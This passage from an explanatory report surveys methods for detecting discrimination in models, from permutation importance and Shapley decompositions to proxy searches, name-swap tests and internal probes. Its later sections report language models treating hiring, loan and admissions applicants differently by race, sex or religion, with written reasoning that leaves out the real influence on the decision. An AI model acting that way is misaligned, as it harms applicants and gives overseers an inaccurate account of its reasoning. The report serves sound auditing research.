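Calzavara and colleagues prove that every condition the program returns is correct, even if the analyst stops the search early. If the program runs long enough, the conditions cover everyone outside the boxes. The boxes may be larger than necessary, so a person inside one may not be a victim of discrimination.

They applied the method to forests of up to 13 trees, each with at most six levels of questions. For the largest forest trained on German credit data, the condition that covered the most people was having no checking account, savings of a known amount and no other instalment plans. For anyone who meets this condition, changing the sex on the form does not change the predicted credit risk. But 37.5% of test applicants fell inside the boxes, where the program could not rule out an effect of sex. The figure for the largest Adult forest was 0.6% in the test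 sample and 23.5% for randomly generated people, so sex can have no effect on a forest's predictions for nearly everyone in a test sample and still affect them for unusual combinations of features.

The largest forests took between 13 seconds and about 30 minutes to analyse, depending on the dataset. The time grows exponentially with the number and depth of the trees, and many random forests have a hundred trees or more. The method also checks only direct dependence, so any forest trained without sex as an input passes, even if it uses proxies for sex.

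### What favours each route

For tabular records, a readable model is often almost as accurate as an opaque one. Across Chang and colleagues' ten datasets, the explainable boosting machine had an average AUROC of 0.866, the same as the best opaque model and slightly above the random forest's 0.855. It did worse than the random forest on some datasets, such as one set of intensive care records, where it scored 0.834 and the random forest 0.860. An organisation can measure the difference on its own data by training both kinds of model before it chooses. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine to screen welfare applications. Additive models are poorly suited to images and text, because a curve for a single pixel has little meaning.

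A surrogate is useful mainly to people who cannot replace the model or see inside it. Building one takes only a sample of scored cases, and it can reveal a dependence that nobody thought to test for, such as the unexpected treatment of young defendants in the Compas scores. If the examiner can also run the original model, changing the suspect feature in real cases will show whether the original shares the dependence. An organisation that owns the model has less reason to rely on a copy. It could use an interpretable copy to make the decisions if the copy closely matches the original in every group, and researchers who want interpretable models for all high-stakes decisions would prefer this.

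## Measuring how much a rule depends on a sensitive variable

An examiner who can run the original rule can change its inputs and record how the outputs change, without needing a copy of the rule. Several methods work this way, and they can give very different figures for the same rule because they measure different kinds of dependence.

The invented town from earlier shows the differences. Its rule accepts everyone from South, where 80% of group A and 20% of the equally large group B live, and nobody from North. Its demographic parity difference is therefore 60 percentage points. Suppose now that each record lists both district and group, but the rule uses only the district.

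### Shuffling one feature

Permutation importance is the loss of accuracy when an examiner scrambles one feature. The examiner first measures the rule's average loss on a test sample. They then shuffle that feature among the people in the sample, so that each person gets somebody else's value but keeps their own values for everything else. Finally, they run the same rule again, without retraining it:

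importance of feature j = average loss after shuffling j − average loss before.

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) divide the two losses instead of subtracting them, so a value of 1 means the rule's accuracy does not rely on the feature.

In the town, the labels are the decisions of the panel that accepted 70% of group A and 30% of group B. The rule gets 38% of these labels wrong. Shuffling group membership changes no predictions, so its importance is zero and its ratio is 1. Shuffling the district raises the error rate to 50%, so its importance is 12 percentage points and its ratio is 1.32.

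A conditional version of the test can reveal that district is a proxy. Fisher and colleagues propose shuffling a feature only among people who match on the other features. If the examiner shuffles district only within each group, the errors stay at 38%, because within a group the panel's decisions had nothing to do with district. The ratio falls from 1.32 to 1, so district helps predict the panel's decisions only through its link with group membership. When there are many features, few people match exactly, and the examiner has to estimate how the shuffled feature depends on the others.

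Both versions measure a feature's contribution to accuracy, which depends on the labels. Suppose the examiner tests the rule against true qualifications, and in each district half of each group is qualified. The rule is then wrong half the time, both before and after the examiner shuffles district, so the importance of district is zero even though the rule uses nothing else. Counting changed decisions avoids this problem, because shuffling district changes half of the decisions and shuffling membership changes none.

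Equally accurate models can rely on different features, so Fisher and colleagues also calculated the range of reliance across a broad class of models whose loss was at most about 10% above a reference model's. The models predicted the Compas score for violent reoffending from five features of 3,373 Black and White defendants. Shuffling race and sex together multiplied the loss by 1.00 to 1.56, depending on the model. Shuffling age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony multiplied it by 1.77 to 3.61.

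Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score. That conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relies on race and sex as much as Compas does. Their method also counts any racial effect of prior offences as reliance on prior offences, not on race.

Shuffling can also create records of people who could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values tests the model on pregnant men. No training case resembles them, so the model's output is little more than a guess.

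Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 cases with ten features of known weight. Two features with a weight of 1 had a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked these two above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. In linear models, it ranked them correctly. Permutation importance can therefore exaggerate a sensitive attribute that has strong proxies when the model is flexible. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the feature and retraining, shuffling it conditional on the other features, or building a simpler copy of the model.

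### Changing one feature for everyone

A partial dependence curve shows the average output when the examiner gives everyone the same value of one feature and leaves the rest of each record alone. For feature j and value v,

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) × [ f(x₁ with j set to v) + … + f(xₙ with j set to v) ].

If the examiner changes everyone's membership to A, half of them still live in South, so the average output is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if the examiner changes everyone to B, so the curve for membership is flat. The curve for district rises from 0 in North to 1 in South. This method repeats Collier's experiment at St George's for a whole population, changing one feature at a time.

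A partial dependence curve is an average, so it can hide opposite effects. Suppose a different rule accepts members of A who live in South and members of B who live in North. Its curve for membership is also flat at 0.5, yet changing any person's membership reverses the decision. The rule accepts 80% of each group, so the demographic parity difference does not reveal the dependence either. An individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate curve for each person, reveals it because half of the curves go up and half go down.

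### Dividing one person's output among the features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between one person's output and the average output. The calculation starts with none of the person's features fixed and fixes them one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected output. It then averages these changes over every possible order. For feature j out of m features,

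φⱼ = sum over all sets S without j of [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S have the person's own values, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features there are two orders, and each has a weight of one half.

To calculate v(S), the analyst must fill in the features that are not fixed. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of doing this. Interventional Shapley values draw the missing features from the whole population, which breaks their link with the fixed ones. Observational values, also called conditional values, draw them only from people who share the fixed features, which keeps the link. The table applies both to an accepted member of group A.

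| Expected output, v(S) | Link broken | Link kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only membership of A fixed | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Only South fixed | 1 | 1 |
| Both fixed | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of membership** | ½ × (0 + 0) = **0** | ½ × (0.3 + 0) = **0.15** |
| **Shapley value of district** | ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = **0.5** | ½ × (0.5 + 0.2) = **0.35** |

Both columns divide the same total of 0.5, the difference between this person's output of 1 and the average of 0.5. They give membership different shares because they measure different things. Breaking the link measures how the output changes when the examiner sets a person's membership and picks the district at random. Setting membership does not change the output, because the rule does not use membership.

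A calculation that keeps the link between membership and district measures how much a person's membership reveals about the rule's output. Learning only that an applicant belongs to A should raise the estimated chance of acceptance from 50% to 80%, a change of 0.30. If the district is already known, learning the membership changes the estimate by 0. The value of 0.15 is the average of these two changes. This value is correct, but it does not mean that the rule uses membership.

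Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one team that recommends breaking the link for almost every purpose, because keeping it confuses association with cause. Another team, working on risk management, recommends keeping the link, because breaking it tests the model on combinations of features that never occur. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses an example much like the district rule to argue that keeping the link can produce misleading values.

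Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they tested this on two problems. In the first, they took a model of loan defaults and set each applicant's most important features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they chose the features by values that break the link. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They found more of the 40 with values that keep the link, because those values gave credit to informative genes that the model had left out.

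The same property can expose a proxy. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths among 25,535 people without using body mass index. Body mass index received a value of zero when they broke its correlation with the other features, but it received some of the credit when they kept the correlation, because the model used features correlated with it. They suggest keeping the correlation to detect a model's dependence on a deleted sensitive attribute.

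The credit also depends on which features the analyst includes. If the analyst explains the town's rule by district alone, district gets the full 0.5. Adding membership reduces this to 0.35 when the link is kept, although the rule has not changed. Values that keep the link are also harder to calculate, because the analyst has to estimate how all the features vary together.

The two versions are most useful together for an examiner looking for bias. If the membership value is zero with the link broken but clearly different from zero with the link kept, this suggests that the rule depends on the sensitive variable indirectly.

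### Dividing the gap itself

To get a global measure, analysts often average the absolute sizes of people's Shapley values. In the town, with the link broken, this gives district an importance of 0.5 in both groups. Absolute values don't show that district helps most of group A and harms most of group B. If the analyst keeps the signs, district contributes +0.3 on average in group A and −0.3 in group B, and the difference of 0.6 is the whole gap.

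Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, use this property to divide the demographic parity difference among the features. They multiply each output by 1/p(A) for members of A and by −1/p(B) for members of B, where p is the group's share of the population. They then calculate Shapley values for these weighted outputs and average them over everyone. The result for each feature is

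contribution of j to the gap = average φⱼ in group A − average φⱼ in group B.

Each person's Shapley values add up to their output minus the overall average. That average cancels in the subtraction, so the contributions add up exactly to the gap.

| Person | Membership, link broken | District, link broken | Membership, link kept | District, link kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in South (80% of A) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
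| A in North (20% of A) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.15 | −0.65 |
| B in South (20% of B) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.65 |
| B in North (80% of B) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| Contribution to the gap | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

District accounts for all 60 points if the link is broken, as it is in Begley and colleagues' main formula. If the link is kept, membership and district account for 30 points each.

Begley and colleagues tested the method on a neural network trained on the Adult income data. They retrained the network with a penalty for changing its output when only sex changed. The retrained network no longer depended on sex, and sex no longer contributed to the gap. But the new network agreed with the old one on more than 98% of test cases, and the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The contributions of marital status and relationship (the person's role in the family, such as husband or wife) rose. Retraining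 can shift contributions between features, but it cannot reduce their sum without reducing the gap.

A small total can consist of large contributions that cancel out. Begley and colleagues corrected another model to bring the gap close to zero. In that model, the contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other features.

The same approach can divide an equal opportunity difference among a model's features. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) adds a test of whether each contribution could be due to chance. The paper applies it to a model that predicted high income from four features, with an equal opportunity difference of 0.482 in favour of men. Age contributed 0.430 and working hours 0.281, while marital status reduced the gap by 0.296. Education contributed 0.067, which was not statistically significant.

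Marital status had widened the gap that Begley and colleagues measured. The two studies used different models and features and divided different gaps, so saying that marital status causes the unfairness would oversimplify both. The division also depends on the formula used. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues compared Shapley values with other formulas from game theory that divide the same total, and the contribution of age ranged from 0.409 to 0.817 across them.

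### Influence through other features

An examiner can remove all trace of an attribute from the data and measure the effect, instead of dividing credit between the attribute and its proxies. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) alters the other features just enough that nobody could predict the attribute from them. It then runs the original model on the altered data and measures the attribute's indirect influence by the fall in accuracy.

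For a numerical feature, the method keeps each person's rank within their group but gives both groups the same distribution. If the median test score is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, the median person in each group gets 55. For a categorical feature, it moves people between categories until both groups have the same share in each category. In the town, it would reassign people until half of each group lived in South. The rule's agreement with the panel would fall from 62% to 50%, so membership has an indirect influence of 12 percentage points, although its permutation importance is zero.

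Adler and colleagues alter one feature at a time, so a combination of altered features may still reveal the attribute. Because the method measures accuracy, it also has the same weakness as permutation importance. The town's rule would show no indirect influence if it were tested against true qualifications that are equal in both groups and districts.

In *Disentangling Influence*, Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019) instead measure changes in the model's output. They train one neural network to convert a person's other features into numbers that contain no information about the sensitive attribute, and a second to rebuild those features from the numbers and the attribute. An examiner can then change the attribute, rebuild the other features to match, and run the model being examined on the result. The attribute's Shapley value in this combined system includes its effect through proxies,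 and can be calculated for one person or a whole group.

The test used a model that added two numbers, x and y, and ignored the other features, such as 2x and x². Ordinary Shapley values showed influence only for x and y. With a perfect, hand-built conversion, 2x and x² had the same influence as x, and random noise had none. With trained networks, the results were less exact, and noise sometimes appeared to have influence. An examiner who uses the method should therefore check how accurately the networks rebuild the features and whether the attribute can still be inferred from the converted numbers. The values for different attributes come from different networks, so they do not add up to the model's output.

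### Finding the proxies

A measure of indirect influence does not necessarily identify the proxy. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines a proxy as a part of a model whose association with the sensitive attribute is at least ε and whose influence on the decision is at least δ. Both conditions are necessary because association alone would flag features that the rule ignores, and influence alone would flag district even in a town where both groups were spread evenly across districts.

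*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a search algorithm that splits the model's program in every possible way into an inner part and the remainder, and returns each inner part that exceeds both thresholds. Because an inner part can combine several features, the search can find joint proxies that a feature-by-feature check would miss. But the search needs access to the program itself, and it can miss a large set of weak proxies that have a strong influence only together.

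Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, give a logical definition of a proxy. Under it, a feature is a proxy for sex in a given context if the context alone doesn't determine a person's sex but the context and the feature's value together do. They apply this definition to explanations that list a minimal set of a person's features that guarantees the decision, so anyone who shares those features gets the same result.

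Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, a man whom a simplified model of German credit data rates as a good risk. The explanation for his rating lists his age, savings, length of last loan, loan purpose (a car) and marital status (single). Sex is not on the list, but the data contain no single women who borrowed for a car. The explanation therefore applies only to men, and Sonna and Grastien classify it as proxy discrimination.

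They also prove that whenever a proxy exists, two rules can be built that make the same decision about every real person, even though only one passes the test of changing the sensitive attribute alone. The rules differ only for people who cannot exist in this example, such as a single woman borrowing for a car. A direct test can therefore fail a rule because of decisions it would never make about a real person.

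Sonna and Grastien nevertheless judge Yahya's treatment fair, because a woman with the same age, savings and loan length who is not single also gets a good rating. This assumes that being single is the same evidence about a man's creditworthiness as not being single is about a woman's. Their definition of a proxy is also strict. District would not count as one in the town, despite the 60-point gap, because it does not determine anyone's group. The German dataset has only 1,000 people, so the absence of single women with car loans may be due to chance.

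### Comparing what would change the decision

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a person's record that would reverse the decision. In *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, Goethals, Martens and Calders compare these explanations across groups. To find direct dependence, they look for explanations that change only the sensitive attribute. In a model of reoffending by young people in Catalonia, 25% of the foreigners predicted to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction if their records had listed them as local, while no local would have benefited from being listed as foreign.

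The researchers then deleted foreign status and retrained the model. The explanations for foreigners now included a change of national group more often than those for locals did, which identified national group as a proxy for foreign status. Most counterfactual methods are designed to give people advice they can follow, so they exclude changes that people cannot make, such as this one. Goethals and colleagues include them because an impossible change can be the clearest sign of bias.

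The result depends on whom the examiner counts. In the town, every rejected person has the same counterfactual explanation, which is that moving to South would get them accepted. The two groups look identical if the examiner counts only rejected people, but the explanation applies to 80% of everyone in group B and 20% of everyone in group A.

### Local explanations as bias detectors

In *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (2025), Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues tested whether averages of local explanations reveal the same bias as a comparison of outcomes. They trained random forests to predict high income from the Adult data and from 2023 census surveys of California and Louisiana. They then used LIME, Shapley values from the SHAP software, and a counterfactual method called DiCE to explain the predictions for 100 people from each group and type of outcome (50 in Louisiana).

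The LIME and SHAP columns in the table cover people whom the model predicted to have a high income. They show how much more the attribute contributed for men than for women, or for White people than for Black people. The DiCE column covers people predicted to have a low income. It shows, in percentage points, how much more often the attribute had to change for women than for men, or for Black people than for White people.

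| Data and attribute | Gap in selection rates | LIME | SHAP | DiCE | Gap after deleting the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.5 points | 0.132 | 0.014 | 43 | 15.2 points |
| Adult, race | 9.9 | 0.002 | −0.092 | 66 | 10.2 |
| California, sex | 10.8 | 0.116 | 0.076 | 10 | 6.4 |
| California, race | 13.7 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 52 | 12.4 |
| Louisiana, sex | 25.6 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 16 | 12.9 |
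| Louisiana, race | 26.1 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 62 | 15.5 |

All three methods detected a difference by sex in every dataset, and LIME and SHAP gave their largest values in Louisiana, where the gaps were largest. The results for race were less clear. In the Adult data, White people had the higher selection rate, but LIME showed almost no difference in the contribution of race and SHAP showed one in the opposite direction. LIME also gave sex a larger difference than race in all three datasets, while DiCE did the reverse. The size of an attribute's contribution therefore does not reliably indicate the size of the gap.

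The results depended on the averaging method and, for SHAP, on the choice of cases. When Papanikou and colleagues averaged absolute contributions in the Adult data, LIME gave sex almost the same importance for men and women. When they kept the signs, LIME showed that sex raised men's predictions and lowered women's. SHAP's difference by sex was 0.014 for all positive predictions, 0.032 for correct ones and 0.004 for wrong ones, while LIME's stayed between 0.131 and 0.132.

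With DiCE, the researchers also measured the total distance between each person's record and its counterfactual. This distance was usually larger for women and Black people. But among people in Louisiana whose income the model had wrongly predicted to be low, it was larger for men (3.62) than for women (3.20).

Deleting the sensitive attribute reduced most of the gaps, but the gap by race in the Adult data grew slightly. With sex deleted from those data, the contributions of marital status and relationship increased, as they did in Begley and colleagues' experiment.

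To check the explanations, Papanikou and colleagues replaced features with their average values, starting with those that each method ranked highest. Predictions changed faster than when they replaced features in random order. This is evidence that the methods can identify features that matter to the model, but it does not test whether the methods measure differences between groups correctly.

Explaining only people with a favourable prediction can also hide a gap. In the town, everyone the rule accepts lives in South. With the link broken, membership therefore has a value of 0 and district a value of 0.5 for all of them, regardless of group. The 60-point gap appears only when the examiner includes the people the rule rejects.

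### Tracing a gap to training cases

Once an examiner knows which features produce a gap, they may want to know which training cases made the rule use those features. The direct method is to delete a set of cases, retrain the rule and measure the gap again:

effect of set S = gap after training on all cases − gap after training without S.

Suppose the town's training sample has 1,000 people. The panel accepted 190 of the 500 people in North and rejected 310, of whom 280 belonged to group B. Deleting any one case doesn't change the rule, because most of the remaining cases in North are still rejections. Deleting 121 of group B's rejections there leaves more acceptances than rejections, so the retrained rule accepts everyone and the gap falls from 60 points to zero. The examiner therefore has to test sets of cases, which they can define by short conditions such as "group B, North, rejected".

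Retraining a large model once for every possible set of cases would take too long. A faster method, called an influence estimate, calculates how the fitted model would change if one case counted slightly less, and adds up these changes over the set. It needs a rule that returns a score, because a score changes a little with each case. If the town's rule returns the share of people accepted in each district, the average scores of the two groups differ by 14.4 percentage points. Deleting one of group B's rejections in North reduces this gap by about 0.046 points, so the estimate for 120 of them is 5.5 points. The true reduction, found by retraining, is 7.2 points. An examiner can use the estimates to choose the most promising sets, then retrain without each one to confirm its effect.

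A large effect does not prove that the labels in a set are wrong. Deleting all 400 members of group A in South would also remove the gap, because most of the remaining cases there would be rejections and the retrained rule would reject everyone.

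## Finding bias in models of text and images

A model may infer a person's race or sex from a name, a college, a dialect, a face or a scan. An examiner can't delete, shuffle or change race directly in a résumé or photograph, as they could if it were a column in a table of applicants. They can instead change one of these cues and compare the outputs, score how much each word or image region contributes to an output, or look for the attribute in the model's internal activity. Changing a cue is the most direct test of whether it affects decisions. Scores and internal activity can point to cues that nobody thought to change, but they are easier to misread.

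### Changing only the cue

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a version of Collier's experiment on 14 language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and answer written requests. They wrote pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively White, and asked each model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs.

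Only the pairs that get different answers contribute to a gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain it, the researchers used McNemar's statistic,

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the two counts. Here it is 509²/1,396, or about 186, and any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The gap is a little larger than the 1.6 points that human recruiters showed in the field experiment with 83,000 invented applications.

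Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that favoured men, while ten of the other 12 tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The panel has only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation.

A model that shows little bias in a simple test can show more in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés under different names, along with instructions not to discriminate. With little other context, the gaps between demographic groups were about 2 points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Adding Meta's details raised Mistral Small 24B's gap from 2 to 11 points in favour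 of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for written reasoning first removed these gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back.

Whenever the added context produced a gap, it favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same after they deleted it. Since small changes to the prompt had large effects, an examiner should test a model with the instructions and context that the employer uses.

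Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found bias in the opposite direction in six small models by varying the wording of job advertisements. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, and asking for "seamless cultural fit" lowered non-White candidates' scores. The effect sizes were 0.31 for women and 0.65 to 0.76 for non-White candidates, on a scale where 0 means that neither set of scores tends to be higher and 1 means that the two sets do not overlap. The candidate profiles stated sex or race outright, and a follow-up experiment found that this was the main cause of the bias, so the results may not hold for résumés that only imply sex or race.

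A cue can also carry more than one meaning. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. But colleges also differ in prestige and region, so this comparison alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

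### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit a bias that affects the answer. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's reasoning did not mention race or sex for any of them.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such unmentioned influences. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, the program writes two versions of an application, one with the attribute and one without, and compares the decisions. It reports an attribute that significantly shifts decisions in one direction if the model making the decisions cites that attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases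 where the decision flipped.

The researchers applied the method to seven models in hiring, lending and university admissions. The table gives some of the largest effects.

| Task and model | Who gained | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, QwQ-32B | Spanish speakers | 4.0 points |
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnic minorities | 6.0 |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | People with good English | 4.8 |
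| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | People who wrote formally | 4.4 |
| Admissions, QwQ-32B | Women | 6.0 |
| Admissions, Gemma 3 12B | People without White-sounding names | 5.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often than members of majority religions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one and minor in the other. Its reasoning never mentioned religion, and either response, read alone, would have seemed a plausible financial argument.

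To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a bias, either secretly or openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly left out all 40 open ones. The evidence for individual findings is weaker, because about a third of the reported biases had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The rewritten applications may also differ in more than the intended attribute. The method also does not determine whether an influence is unfair. For example, a lender might have a legitimate reason to consider how well an applicant communicates.

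A model can mention race more often than another without being fairer. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one attribute related to race in 67.5% of its responses, and GPT-4.1 cited it in 6%. Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. The program counts that as a mention, so it can drop a bias from its results even if the bias still affects Grok's decisions.

*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five language models. In most cases, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6. A mention of race in a model's reasoning is a good reason to run a name-swap test, but an examiner should run one even if the reasoning never mentions race.

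### Scoring words in hate speech detection

Another way to look for bias is to score how much each word contributed to a prediction. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether these scores can identify biased predictions, choose the fairest of several models, and help train a fairer one. They used online comments that mention a racial, gender or religious group, leaving out those with slurs. They trained two of their five models, BERT and RoBERTa, on labelled comments, and simply asked the other three, which were general language models, whether a comment was toxic.

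The study's main measure of bias is individual unfairness, which is how much a prediction depends on the group that the comment mentions:

unfairness of x = | f(x) − average of f(x with another group's words) |

where f is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims an 80% probability of being toxic, and the same comment a probability of 60% when it is about Christians and 50% when it is about Jews. The unfairness is 80 − 55 = 25 points. For comments about race, the average was 3.17 points for BERT and 2.55 for the language model Qwen3-4B.

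The researchers compared 16 ways to score words. One method, occlusion, hides a word and records how much the probability changes. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output would change if each of the many numbers that represent a word changed slightly, then combine the results into one score. They can average the results or take their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Results of 3 and −3 average to zero, but their L2 norm is about 4.2.

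For each prediction, the researchers took the score of the word that named the group and checked whether that score rose with individual unfairness. Occlusion worked best for BERT, and L2 scores worked best for Qwen3-4B, while averaged scores did much worse. The researchers also asked language models to judge bias in Qwen3-4B's predictions. The table compares the results for 4,000 predictions about race.

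| How the prediction was flagged | Number flagged | Average unfairness if flagged | Average unfairness if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group word's gradient score (L2) in the top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B listed the group word among the five most influential | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| Qwen3-4B judged its own answer biased | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B judged the answer biased | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |

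The half with the highest gradient scores contained 98% of all the unfairness. Qwen3-4B's judgment of its own answers was misleading, since the answers it called biased were much fairer than the rest. But the gradient flag's correlation with unfairness was only 0.194, so it is weak evidence about any single prediction.

Word scores were less reliable for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of BERT and four of Qwen3-4B, most of which they had altered to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by the average score of group words in a few hundred comments, then checked the ranking against unfairness in a separate test sample. No scoring method consistently did as well as swapping the group words in the same comments and measuring unfairness directly. Direct measurement ranked the Qwen3-4B versions perfectly, and it usually took less computation than scoring. The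 researchers suggest that reducing bias also changes how a model's scores behave, so the same score may mean different things in two versions.

To reduce bias in training, the researchers added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × average score of the group words

A larger α makes the model rely less on those words but may reduce its accuracy. The researchers chose the α that best balanced accuracy and fairness on held-out comments. The penalty consistently narrowed the gap between groups in false negative rates (the share of toxic comments that the model misses), often with little loss of accuracy. It narrowed other gaps less consistently. An earlier study found that such penalties could make models less fair, but its researchers chose α for accuracy alone.

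Penalizing a model for high scores during training could also hide its bias from an examiner who uses the same scores. Occlusion and most L2 scores still detected unfair predictions after this training. Scores based on attention, the weights a network uses to combine information from different words, became much less reliable, especially when the penalty was also based on attention.

Individual unfairness can fall while gaps between groups grow. When the researchers trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the group words swapped, its average unfairness for race fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the gap in false negative rates grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points. A model can treat a comment the same way whichever group it names and still miss more of the abuse aimed at one group, because real comments about different groups differ in their other words.

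All these tests need a list of words that mark a group, but a comment in African-American English may contain none of them. A 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others, cited by Wang and colleagues, found systematic bias against that dialect in hate speech detectors. Dialect affects grammar, spelling and vocabulary together, so to test for this bias an examiner would have to rewrite the whole comment, which could also change its tone.

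### Scoring regions of an image

For images, the equivalent of a word score is a saliency map, which shows how much each pixel contributed to the output. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues, in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities. Neckties were a proxy for being male, and the researchers selected the training photographs so that neckties were also linked to the smile label. They then drew a rectangle around the necktie area and calculated

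share of relevance = relevance inside the rectangle / relevance in the whole image.

The maps showed that the network used the necktie area, and in smiling people who wore a tie, that area counted against a smile.

The researchers then tried several corrections. Moving the threshold at which a score counts as a smile changed decisions but not the maps, so an examiner who looked only at the maps would have missed the change. Two methods that altered the network's internal response to neckties shifted relevance towards the face. They also reduced the gaps in error rates, though nobody had trained them to do so, and made the network somewhat less accurate.

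A rectangle can mark a necktie because a necktie has a definite place in the picture. Sex and age can affect the whole face, and a map that highlights the mouth does not show whether the network is using the smile, the lipstick or the beard.

### Looking for the attribute inside the model

A network turns each input into intermediate lists of numbers before producing its output. An examiner can test whether these numbers contain information about a sensitive attribute by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* describes a probe of a network that had learned to draw outlines in photographs of faces. The probe predicted the person's sex with an AUROC of 0.979, even though the labels contained no added bias and the network's task was unrelated to sex.

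This result does not show that the network used sex to draw the outlines. Suppose a smile detector calculates one number for how strongly the picture appears to contain a necktie and another for the shape of the mouth, but its output depends only on the mouth. A probe could predict sex quite well from the necktie number, even though changing that number would never change the output. Men's and women's faces differ, so a network that represents faces in enough detail will almost inevitably contain information about sex. A probe can also fail when the network does contain this information, because a simple classifier can miss information stored in a complicated form.

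A change in the result is more informative. When the researchers shrank the outlines in half of the women's labels and retrained the network, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.998. With all of the women's labels shrunk, the distance between the average internal numbers for men and women was 2.5 times as large as with the original labels. The network had to tell the sexes apart to draw smaller outlines for women. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* reports a similar effect. Models trained on biased labels contained more information about the group when the group was easier to identify from the images. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant link. But an examiner rarely has a version of the model trained on clean labels for comparison.

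### Editing the model's internal activity

An examiner can test whether a model uses an attribute by changing the internal numbers that represent it and checking whether the model's decisions change. Karvonen and Marks did this with four open models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect and edit. They first ran the models on artificial decision scenarios and averaged the internal numbers separately for Black and White people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model distinguishes race. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

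When the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces its internal numbers v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

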